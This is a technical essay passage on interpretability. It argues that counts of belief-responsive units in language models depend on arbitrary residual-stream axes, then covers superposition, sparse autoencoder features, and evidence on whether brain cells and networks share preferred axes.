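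We can therefore reasonably ask what a single MLP neuron responds to, although it may respond to a mix of unrelated things. For residual-stream dimensions, Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that one should look for meaningful directions instead. Their example is the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", which gives a gender direction whichever axes are used.

### One responsive unit or four

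A small example shows what rotation does to a count of responsive units. Take a residual stream with four dimensions. On false-belief trials the average vector differs from the average on true-belief trials by

(2, 0, 0, 0)

and on single trials every dimension varies randomly and independently around its average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first dimension differs between the trial types by four standard deviations. The other three do not differ at all, so one unit in four is responsive, or 25%.

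Now rotate the stream by half the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, a square of ones and minus ones whose rows are at right angles to each other:

| New dimension | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Belief signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 2 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | 1 |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | 1 |
| 4 | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | 1 |

Each row contains the weights for combining the old dimensions into one new dimension. The signal is now (1, 1, 1, 1). The noise in each new dimension still has a standard deviation of 0.5, because its variance is 4 × ¼ × 0.25 = 0.25. The trial types therefore differ by two standard deviations in all four dimensions. With 38 trials of each type, as in the belief study, a statistical test would almost always detect a difference that large. The share of responsive units has risen from 25% to 100%.

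The information about belief has not changed. The averages are still √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 apart, and the best possible classifier, which splits trials halfway between them, sorts 97.7% correctly in either set of axes. The first dimension alone gives that accuracy in the old axes, while in the new ones any single dimension gives about 84% and adding up all four gives 97.7%.

In a full-sized model, a feature that points in a random direction is spread much more thinly. The squares of its coordinates add up to the square of its length, so each of its d coordinates is typically about 1/√d of that length, or about 1/90 with 8,192 dimensions. A belief signal of length 2 would change each dimension by roughly 0.02, and against noise of 0.5, no test of single dimensions with 76 trials could detect that. About as many dimensions would pass the test as if there were no signal, although anyone who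 knew the right direction could still sort 97.7% of the trials correctly.

A rotation can also put the whole difference between the two trial types' averages on one axis. In any model, that difference is a single vector, so one can choose the first axis to point along it. Both trial types then have the same average on every other axis. In layer 25 of Falcon-40B, where Jamali and colleagues counted about 516 responsive dimensions, such a rotation would leave little more than one. It would not change the model's answer to any false-belief question.

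### What survives in the belief study

The percentages of responsive dimensions, including the 6.3% peak in Falcon-40B, therefore depend on both the model and its native axes, as does the comparison with the 23% of cells in the human study. The rise in the percentage with model size could depend less on the axes, since a stronger belief signal might make more dimensions count as responsive in most sets of axes. Jamali and colleagues did not repeat the count after random rotations, which would have tested this.

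Their decoding result does not have this problem. Their logistic regression predicts the trial type from a weighted sum of the dimensions, w·x, plus a constant, and chooses the weights w by minimising

C × (total prediction error) + ½(w₁² + … + w_d²)

with C = 1. The second part is an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. If one rotates the data, the weights Qw give the same weighted sums as before, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. They also have the same penalty, because rotation preserves the length of w. The best weights for the rotated data are thus the old ones rotated, and the predictions are identical on every trial. The step before the regression, averaging each dimension over the words of the question, is also unaffected, since the average of rotated vectors is the rotated average.

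The 81% accuracy for Falcon-40B would therefore be the same in any rotated copy of the model, though this depends on details of the method. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, would favour a weight vector that lies along an axis. For example, the penalty is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) but 2 for (½, ½, ½, ½), although both have length 1. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread before the regression, a common step, would also tie the result to the axes. Jamali and colleagues do not describe using an L1 penalty or rescaling the dimensions.

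The ablation results depend only partly on the choice of basis. When AlKhamissi and colleagues set a group of dimensions to zero, they removed particular directions from the stream, which damaged the model's language. Removing the same directions from a rotated copy would do the same damage, although they would no longer line up with the axes. But the search that selected them does depend on the native basis, because it could only find groups of directions that lie along its axes. Some other group of the same size might contribute more to the model's language ability, or be more specific to it.

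### Comparisons that do not depend on axes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lets researchers compare a brain with a model without relying on either one's axes. It compares how each arranges the same stimuli. For every pair of stories, researchers measure the distance between the two activity patterns, so the 76 stories in the belief study would give 2,850 distances for the model. If they have responses from human cells to the same stories, they can compute the same list for the brain and see how well the two lists correlate. The brain and the model can have different numbers of units, and rotation doesn't change the distances. One common variant uses the correlation between two patterns across units instead of distance. Rotation can change this correlation, because calculating it involves subtracting each pattern's average, much as LayerNorm does.

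Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with similarities instead of distances. Let X be a table of activations with one row per story and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's average. The entries of K = XXᵀ measure how similar each pair of stories is in the first system. If L is the corresponding table for the second system, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of stories. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating the first system turns X into XQᵀ, and XQᵀQXᵀ is again XXᵀ, so the score stays the same. A third method, Procrustes analysis, looks for the rotation that brings two sets of points as close together as possible and measures the distance that remains.

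These methods cannot show whether single units carry anything in particular. In the four-dimensional example, CKA between the original and rotated streams is exactly 1, although one has a unit that carries the whole belief signal and the other spreads it evenly. That difference is what matters to someone looking for anything like a belief cell in a model. A high score can also have little to do with belief. The brain and the model could score high just because, in both, stories about wallets resemble each other more than they resemble stories about apples.

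A stricter similarity measure makes sense where the axes do mean something. Godfrey and colleagues built versions of CKA and Procrustes analysis that ignore only reordering and positive rescaling, the changes that ReLU allows. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the same restriction for Procrustes analysis. Such measures suit MLP neurons, but on the residual stream they would count two rotated copies of the same model as different.

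### Why a cell cannot be rotated

A neuroscientist could also apply the Hadamard rotation to the firing rates of four cells and get a new count of responsive units. But unlike a transformer, a brain has no equivalent version in which the cells fire at the rotated rates. If one cell fires at 3 spikes per second and another at 1, the two-dimensional rotation used earlier would have the second cell fire at −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.8 spikes per second, which is impossible.

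Rewiring a brain so that each cell carried a blend of its neighbours' signals would change what the brain computes. A cell fires when its own voltage crosses a threshold, so mixing the inputs would make each cell fire at different times, and the cells it connects to would receive different spikes. Adding a constant to keep the firing rates positive would not prevent this.

In McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021), Ziv Williams, an author of both belief studies, says that cells within even a small area of the brain do very different things, and that not all of them are involved in social reasoning. The human study's count of 49 responsive cells out of 212 does not depend on how the data are written down, whereas the count of 516 responsive dimensions in Falcon-40B depends on the axes in which the model's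 weights happen to be stored. As with MLP neurons, a threshold makes a cell a well-defined unit but does not guarantee that it carries one clear signal. Experiments are needed to show how far brains align information with single cells.

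## The case that the real units are sparse features

Under superposition, no rotation of the residual stream gives every concept its own axis, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions. The rotation argument alone doesn't rule out such a rotation, since it shows only that the native axes may be arbitrary. If features are in superposition, anyone looking for the counterpart of a belief cell would have to search a set of directions much larger than the set of axes, with few active at any one time.

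### Features as directions

The argument assumes that a model represents each feature as a direction and adds the directions up. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

A feature can be a complicated function of the text. Only the last step, from features to vector, is linear.

Researchers haven't settled on a definition of a feature. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The first is too broad, because "cat plus car" qualifies as readily as "cat". The second excludes concepts that people haven't thought of yet. Elhage and colleagues used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

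Most features are sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs. Few words refer to Martin Luther King, and few sentences describe somebody with a mistaken belief. Two sparse features rarely occur together, so a model can represent both in the same dimensions with little interference.

### When a feature shares a dimension

Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy model that squeezes n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

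h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for the first feature and drop the second, in which case the best it can output for the second is always the average. Or it can point the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the recovered values are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, recovery is perfect, so (0.8, 0) comes out as (0.8, 0). If both are active, they partly cancel, and (0.8, 0.5) comes out as (0.3, 0).

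Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. If both features are equally important and the shared arrangement has no biases, the average errors are

dropping one feature: p/3 − p²/4

sharing the dimension: p²/3

Sharing a dimension causes errors only when both features are active, so its expected error is proportional to p², where p is the probability that each feature is active. Sharing and dropping one feature give equal error at p = 4/7, about 57%. When both features are always active, dropping one gives a quarter of the error of sharing (0.083 against 0.333). When each is active 10% of the time, sharing gives about a ninth of the error of dropping one (0.003 against 0.031). If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only below p = 0.16, because it also causes errors in the more important feature.

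When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks, they found the same outcomes. A feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped, and the boundaries between these outcomes look sharp. In a larger version with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network kept only the five most important features when all of them were always active. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, and eventually all the features shared. A network without the ReLU kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity, because it had no way to filter out the interference.

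### Five features in two dimensions

With five features and two dimensions, the network again kept two perpendicular features when the data were dense. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbours.

The network reads a feature from h by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours in the pentagon interfere by cos 72° = 0.31 and features two steps apart by cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the readings before ReLU, with no bias.

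| Feature | Direction | Reading when only 1 is active | Reading when 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the two negative readings and leaves a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias can remove those as well. If the network lengthens every direction to 1.20 and sets every bias to −0.45, feature 1 reads 1 and the other four read 0. However, weak features then read too low, so a true value of 0.5 reads as 0.28. The trained networks made this kind of adjustment, with longer directions and slightly negative biases.

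Two active features can cause more interference. When features 1 and 3 are active, feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is absent. The pentagon works only because such combinations are rare at high sparsity.

The toy networks also gave perpendicular directions, where possible, to features that tended to appear together, and opposite directions to features that never appeared together. "Tom is right about the jar" and "Tom is wrong about the jar" cannot both be true, so a model might well give them opposite directions.

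### Why high-dimensional spaces have so much room

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A random direction typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any other given direction. The typical dot product of two random directions is therefore 0.71 in two dimensions but only 0.011 in the 8,192 dimensions of Falcon-40B, which puts a typical pair within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle.

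The chance that two random directions have a dot product beyond ±ε is at most

2 × e^(−dε²/2)

For d = 8,192 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 in 10¹⁸. Among 700 million random directions there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so we expect fewer than one pair to exceed the limit. The stream can therefore hold 700 million directions that are all within six degrees of perpendicular to one another, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

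A model could store far more features in these directions than it could use at once, because the small interferences between them add up. If K unrelated features are active at strength 1, together they typically shift the reading of any other feature by about √(K/d). With 300 active features the shift is 0.19, which a threshold can largely filter out. With 8,000 it is about 1, as large as the signal.

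### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity when a unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is one possible explanation for this observation.

Rotation can also make dimensions polysemantic. Suppose that each of the four dimensions in the earlier Hadamard example carries one feature: a mistaken belief, French text, a date or a question. After the rotation, every dimension responds to all four features. There are still only as many features as dimensions, and rotating back gives each feature its own axis again. No rotation can give each of the pentagon's five features its own axis, because there are only two axes.

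Bricken and colleagues found a third cause of polysemanticity. They trained models so sparse that only one MLP neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words and the loss falls to ln 2 = 0.69, so training to predict the next word favours the polysemantic neuron.

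Superposition is a second objection to treating dimensions as cells. It holds whichever axes are chosen, so it does not depend on the rotation argument. The rotation argument does not apply to MLP neurons, but superposition can, since a layer can have more features than neurons. Evidence that training favours the native axes of the residual stream would weaken the rotation argument, but a model with a million features and 8,192 dimensions would still have too few axes to give each feature its own.

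The toy model shows only that superposition can happen. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far their results carried over to real networks. Finding the extra features in a trained language model would be better evidence.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations:

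fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder uses to detect feature i, and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ plus a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

F is the dictionary size, which researchers choose and usually set well above the number of dimensions. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, training minimises the average of

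‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activation. Multiplying each activation by the length of dᵢ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. With five directions in two dimensions, the same vector can be written in many ways. For example, d₁ is 1 × d₁, but it is also 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅. Both are exact, but the first has a total activation of 1 and the second 3.24, so the penalty favours the description with one active feature. The penalty also tends to make activations smaller than they should be, which researchers try to correct in later designs.

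Researchers have to choose λ as well as F. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that this trade-off was smooth, with no bend to mark a correct value of λ. They took this as some evidence that there is no single right way to split up the activations.

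Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger methods for finding sparse descriptions, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, does about as much computation as an MLP layer.

Once they have a dictionary, researchers interpret a feature by collecting the passages of text that activate it most, along with others that activate it less. To interpret thousands of features, they have a language model describe each feature from some of these passages, then use the description to predict the feature's activation on others. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score.

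A high score does not show that the model uses the feature, so researchers also intervene on it. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on two sentences, encoded both, and edited the stream on the first:

x′ = x + Σ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ)dⱼ

where f̄ⱼ is the activation of feature j on the second sentence and the sum runs over the chosen features. Everything else in the vector stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Researchers can also ablate a feature, or clamp it, which means holding it at a chosen high or low value.

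### The first dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. SAE features had higher interpretability scores than native dimensions, random directions or the axes found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers and minimal in the last one. Not every feature was easy to interpret, and the first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Native dimensions did no better than random directions, as the rotation argument predicts.

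One of their features was active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected after "let'". The native dimension that responded most to the same apostrophe was polysemantic. They also changed the model's answer to sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which should end with "Bob". Changing the output by a given amount required editing fewer SAE features than principal components, the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. But the dictionaries lost information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

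Bricken and colleagues studied MLP activations, which are a harder target in one respect because they have a privileged basis. Their model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons.

Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron corresponded to it. The feature's direction had substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity followed it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. In a second model trained from a different random start, another SAE found a feature whose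 activations correlated with the first at 0.91.

One of the team rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that a unit was fairly easy to interpret. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant that the rater could not even guess what the unit represented. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. All these results come from a very small model, and the ratings come from a single person.

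Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

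Some features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the team clamped it at ten times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Another responded to many kinds of error in code, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Clamping it high made the model report an error in correct code, and clamping it low made the model ignore a real one.

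*Scaling Monosemanticity* also checks whether its dictionary features merely duplicate existing units. For 82% of the sampled features, no MLP neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The features also did not correlate strongly with any native dimension of the residual stream. If such features are the model's real units, testing dimensions one at a time does not find them.

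The dictionaries were incomplete, however. The model could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. The number of features per concept also changed with dictionary size. The smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

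These studies made SAE features the leading alternative to neurons, although later tests against MLP neurons and untrained networks have given more mixed results.

### When sparse features are recoverable

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas into a three-step theory for artificial and biological networks. The team's earlier preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), describes the steps in more detail.

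First, networks trained to classify their inputs should represent the underlying causes of the data linearly. This follows from a theorem about networks that reach the best possible solution on data of a certain kind. As an informal check, the team added an image model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both, even though adding the pictures themselves gives a blur.

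Second, a sparse code survives compression. If at most K of N features are active at once, M dimensions are enough to recover them when M is larger than roughly

K × log(N/K)

up to a constant factor. For 300 active features out of 34 million, this is about 3,500, which is fewer than the 8,192 dimensions of Falcon-40B. The requirement grows only slowly with N, so the total number of features matters much less than how many are active together.

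Third, nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers need indirect evidence that they have found them. Klindt and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand each unit, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to understand than a mixture. In one such test, people try to spot the odd word out in a list that is supposed to represent one unit. Klindt and colleagues cite an earlier study of word vectors in which people succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones.

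The team acknowledges that the steps are not fully consistent with each other. The theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as underlying causes, while the second step deals with fewer dimensions than causes. The guarantee in the second step also applies to ideal sparse coding, which an SAE cannot match because its one-layer encoder is too simple. That might explain why SAEs do not always find the same features in different models. The theory therefore gives more support to the claim that sparse features can be recovered in principle than to the claim that any particular dictionary contains them.

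### The belief comparison with features as units

A feature-level version of the belief study could keep its stories and change only the units:

1. Train an SAE on the chosen layer with ordinary text, so that the belief stories have no influence on the dictionary.
2. Run the model on the 76 stories, encode the stream at each word of the question, and average each feature's activation over those words. The encoding has to come before the averaging, because ReLU makes the order matter.
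3. Test each feature for a difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, correcting for the number of tests.
4. Run the survivors on the controls from the human study, especially the outdated photographs and the stories in which Tom watches the jar move.
5. Change the remaining features and see whether the model's answers change.

The rotation argument does not work against this version, because rotating every eᵢ and dᵢ along with the stream leaves the feature activations and the SAE's loss unchanged. Features also resemble cells more than dimensions do, since their activations are usually zero and never negative.

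The share of responsive units, however, would mean even less than before, because it would depend on the size of the dictionary. Thirty passing features would be 0.003% of the smallest Claude dictionary and 0.0001% of the largest, and a larger dictionary might split the same 30 into many more. Neither percentage is comparable with the 23% of cells in the human study. It would be more useful to report which features passed and what they did.

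Step 5 needs two stories in which Tom's beliefs differ. When nobody moves the jar, Tom believes it is on the table, as he does in the false-belief version, so swapping features between these two should change nothing. A better source is the version in which Tom watches through the window, where the right answer is the cupboard. Copying the belief features from that version into the false-belief story should change the answer about where Tom will look from the table to the cupboard, but not the answer about where the jar really is.

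Even a feature that passed might not represent Tom's belief that the jar is on the table. It could instead represent the general idea of being mistaken, or the proposition that the jar is on the table. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that ascribing beliefs and desires is useful because together they predict action. It concerns AI systems' own attitudes, but the same standard suits a model's representation of Tom. A feature for his belief should affect the model's prediction of what he will do, and the effect should depend on whether he wants the jar or wants to avoid it.

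Klindt and colleagues raise another difficulty, the binding problem. If a model only adds up the features for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue triangle and a red square give the same total as a red triangle and a blue square. Similarly, in the jar story, adding features for Tom, you, the table and the cupboard does not show who thinks the jar is where. The model would need features for particular combinations, or some way of linking features that a list of active features does not capture.

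Some studies have already used sparse features to compare models with brains, though not with single cells. Longon, Klindt and Khosla, in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, replaced the units of vision models with SAE features and found that the models then better predicted one another and brain responses. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, used sparse concepts to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. These concepts did as well as ordinary dense vectors and were much easier to interpret. The paper explains that, with dense vectors, different combinations of concepts can give identical predictions, so a good fit does not show which concept a piece of cortex responds to.

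Using sparse features changes only the model's side of the comparison. If cells also respond to mixtures of features, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, a fair comparison would need a sparse dictionary for the brain as well. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on 8 billion vectors, each containing the activity of all 512 model neurons. Jamali and colleagues had 212 cells from 11 patients, far too little data for the same method. Comparing a model's sparse features with single cells is therefore fair only if each cell already responds to roughly one feature.

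## Do brain cells form preferred axes?

The idea that cells are a brain's natural axes combines two claims. The first is convergence, meaning that the same axes recur in different brains, as cells or patches of tissue with similar responses. The second is content, meaning that each axis stands for one thing. These claims are independent, as de Varda and colleagues point out. Two brains could both contain cells that respond to faces and also to loud noises, in which case the axis would recur without standing for one thing.

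### Feature detectors, cell assemblies and concept cells

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about what a single cell's firing represents. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that cells in the primary visual cortex of cats respond to edges at particular orientations, and other neuroscientists then looked for cells that detect more complicated things. Howard Eichenbaum's 2018 review, *Barlow versus Hebb*, names the two sides after Horace Barlow, who treated single cells as feature detectors, and Donald Hebb, who treated the cell assembly, a group of cells that become active together, as the basic unit. One cell can belong to many assemblies, so on Hebb's view its firing need not mean anything definite by itself.

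Some of the best evidence for Barlow's side comes from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Of the 993 units they isolated, 343 were single cells and the rest were small groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate. In total, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to one particular person, landmark, animal or object across very different pictures. One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

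Neuroscientists now call such units concept cells, but the experiment cannot show that each one responds to only one concept. Each patient saw around 90 pictures in a screening session. Suppose somebody knows 10,000 people, places and objects, and a cell responds to one in a hundred of them. The cell responds to 100 things, but a session with 90 pictures would typically reveal only one.

### How the rotation test works

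Convergence is easier to test because it doesn't require deciding what a cell represents. Earlier comparisons between brains mostly ignored the axes. For example, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people's responses to images are correlated along a wide range of shared dimensions, but these are dimensions of the neural population as a whole. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) defend this approach as a useful intermediate level of description that leaves out the roles of individual cells or voxels.

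Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes also agree. The full paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their test compares two systems, such as two brains or a brain and a network, that have responded to the same stimuli:

1. Set some of the stimuli aside. On the rest, match each unit of the second system to the unit of the first whose responses correlate with it most strongly.
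2. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on the stimuli set aside, and average over pairs. Picking the best of thousands of candidates would otherwise produce high correlations by luck.
3. Rotate the axes of the first system a little, match again and measure again. If Q is a random rotation, its fractional power Q^α gives no rotation at α = 0, the full rotation at α = 1 and a smooth path in between.
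4. Search for the rotation that gives the highest score. This shows how well any set of axes could do.

If the native axes are arbitrary, the score should stay level as α rises. If they are the best possible axes for the comparison, no rotation should give a higher score.

Suppose two people have two cells each. In both people, the first cell's rate follows how face-like an image is and the second's follows how place-like it is. If these two properties vary independently and by equal amounts, the matching score is 1. When we rotate the first person's axes by an angle θ, each new axis blends the two signals, and its correlation with the matching cell in the other person is cos θ. The score falls to 0.97 at 15 degrees, 0.87 at 30 and 0.71 at 45, then rises again because each axis now correlates better with the other cell. Over all angles, it averages 0.90. If each person's axes had pointed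 in random directions to begin with, the score would also average 0.90 before rotation, so rotating them would not change the average.

With many cells, the correlation can fall much further. If 1,000 cells had independent, equally strong responses, the best match after a random rotation would correlate at only about 0.11. Real responses overlap, so the fall is smaller. In either case, a fall is evidence that neither system's axes are random, because rotating one system would make no difference on average if the other's axes were random.

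Matching each unit to its best partner has a drawback when two systems differ in size. A very wide network contains something similar to almost any unit, so it can look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, had already designed a measure that avoids this:

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ × corr(unit i, unit j)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching assigned to units i and j, and the shares for each unit in a system must add up to the same total. In their example, two small networks have nothing in common, and a third network contains the units of both. Best-partner matching gives each small network a perfect score of 1 with the large one. Soft matching gives 0.5, since half of the large network has no counterpart in the small one. This problem with best-partner matching matters less in the rotation test, which compares the same two systems before and after the rotation.

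### Networks and brains under rotation

Khosla and Williams first applied gradual rotation to image classifiers. They compared networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images. In every comparison, similarity was highest in the native axes and fell steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. The networks converged on similar axes even though the researchers could not identify a meaning for most of the units, so a positive rotation test cannot settle the older dispute about feature detectors.

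Khosla and colleagues then extended the test to several kinds of neural data and to networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that handled the same sense. Randomly rotating the axes lowered the agreement. De Varda and colleagues later ran the same test on language models. They report that the native axes in perceptual cortex and image networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models.

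The choice of measure can affect conclusions about brains. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with scans of four people who each saw the same 1,000 images three times. A standard regression, which can combine a network's units in any proportions, ranked the networks similarly in three visual regions with supposedly different jobs. Under soft matching, the networks, all trained to recognise objects, fitted the region associated with object recognition best. *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* describes a similar problem with face and scene selectivity, where typical regressions could not distinguish a network whose axes agree with the brain's from one whose axes do not.

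### A voxel is not a cell

Brain scans of this kind use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It measures these changes in voxels, small blocks of tissue that usually contain a hundred thousand cells or more. *Neural population coding* notes that neighbouring cells can respond most strongly to different stimuli, so a voxel may respond quite differently from the cells inside it.

Consider four cells in one voxel. Let f, p and q be how strongly an image suggests a face, a place and food, and let b be a constant large enough to keep every firing rate positive. The cells fire at

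b + f + p,  b + f − p,  b + f + q,  b + f − q

and their average is b + f. The voxel responds only to faces, although none of its cells does. The reverse can also happen: if one cell responded to faces, one to places, one to food and one to words, each cell would be selective but their voxel would respond to all four.

Consistent voxel axes therefore show that cortical tissue is arranged similarly in different people, with enough cells of similar preference close together for the signal to survive averaging. These axes do form a preferred basis, and they fit with the known patches of cortex that respond to faces or places. But they do not show that individual cells have the same preferred axes. Testing that requires single-cell recordings like those in the belief study.

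Single-cell studies of vision often report "axis coding", meaning that a cell's firing rate rises steadily along some direction in a space of image features. This is weaker evidence for preferred axes than the name suggests. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites work by Chang and Tsao in which about 50 such axes describe how macaque face cells encode identity. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, 41% of the visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right showed axis coding.

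However, a weighted sum of two such cells' rates would also show axis coding. If the rates follow a₁·v and a₂·v, where v is the list of image features, then 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second follows (0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂)·v, which is axis coding along the direction 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Axis coding therefore shows that a cell has a direction, but only a comparison across individuals, or with rotated versions of the same data, can show that the direction is preferred.

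### Why a brain would prefer some axes

The firing threshold acts on each cell separately, much as ReLU acts on each MLP neuron. Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether such a nonlinearity is enough to create preferred axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method (2025)* uses new activation functions that act along axes other than the standard ones. The activations clustered around the new axes instead of the standard ones. This is good evidence that the nonlinear function can determine a network's preferred axes, at least in artificial networks.

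Firing rates also cannot fall below zero, and every spike uses energy. Suppose two features are each present a tenth of the time, independently, and contribute f and p spikes per second, each equal to 10 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. With one cell per feature, the two cells together average 2 spikes per second. After a 45-degree rotation, one cell fires at 0.71(f + p) and averages 1.4 spikes per second. The other carries 0.71(f − p), which is sometimes −7.1, so it needs a constant background rate of 7.1 to keep its rate from going negative. The pair now averages 8.5 spikes per second, over four times as many, although the distances between activity patterns are unchanged.

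Another reason for preferred axes is that they reduce wiring. A cell that receives a signal for the presence of a face needs one incoming connection if a single cell carries that signal, but four if the signal is spread over four cells, as in the Hadamard example. Khosla and colleagues report that privileged axes reduce both the number of active cells and the wiring needed to connect to later stages. They also found improved generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

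These pressures do not always lead to the same solution. *Dual-feature selectivity* describes cells in macaque visual cortex that have a raised background firing rate, which one visual feature increases and another reduces. The ability to signal in both directions may make up for the extra spikes.

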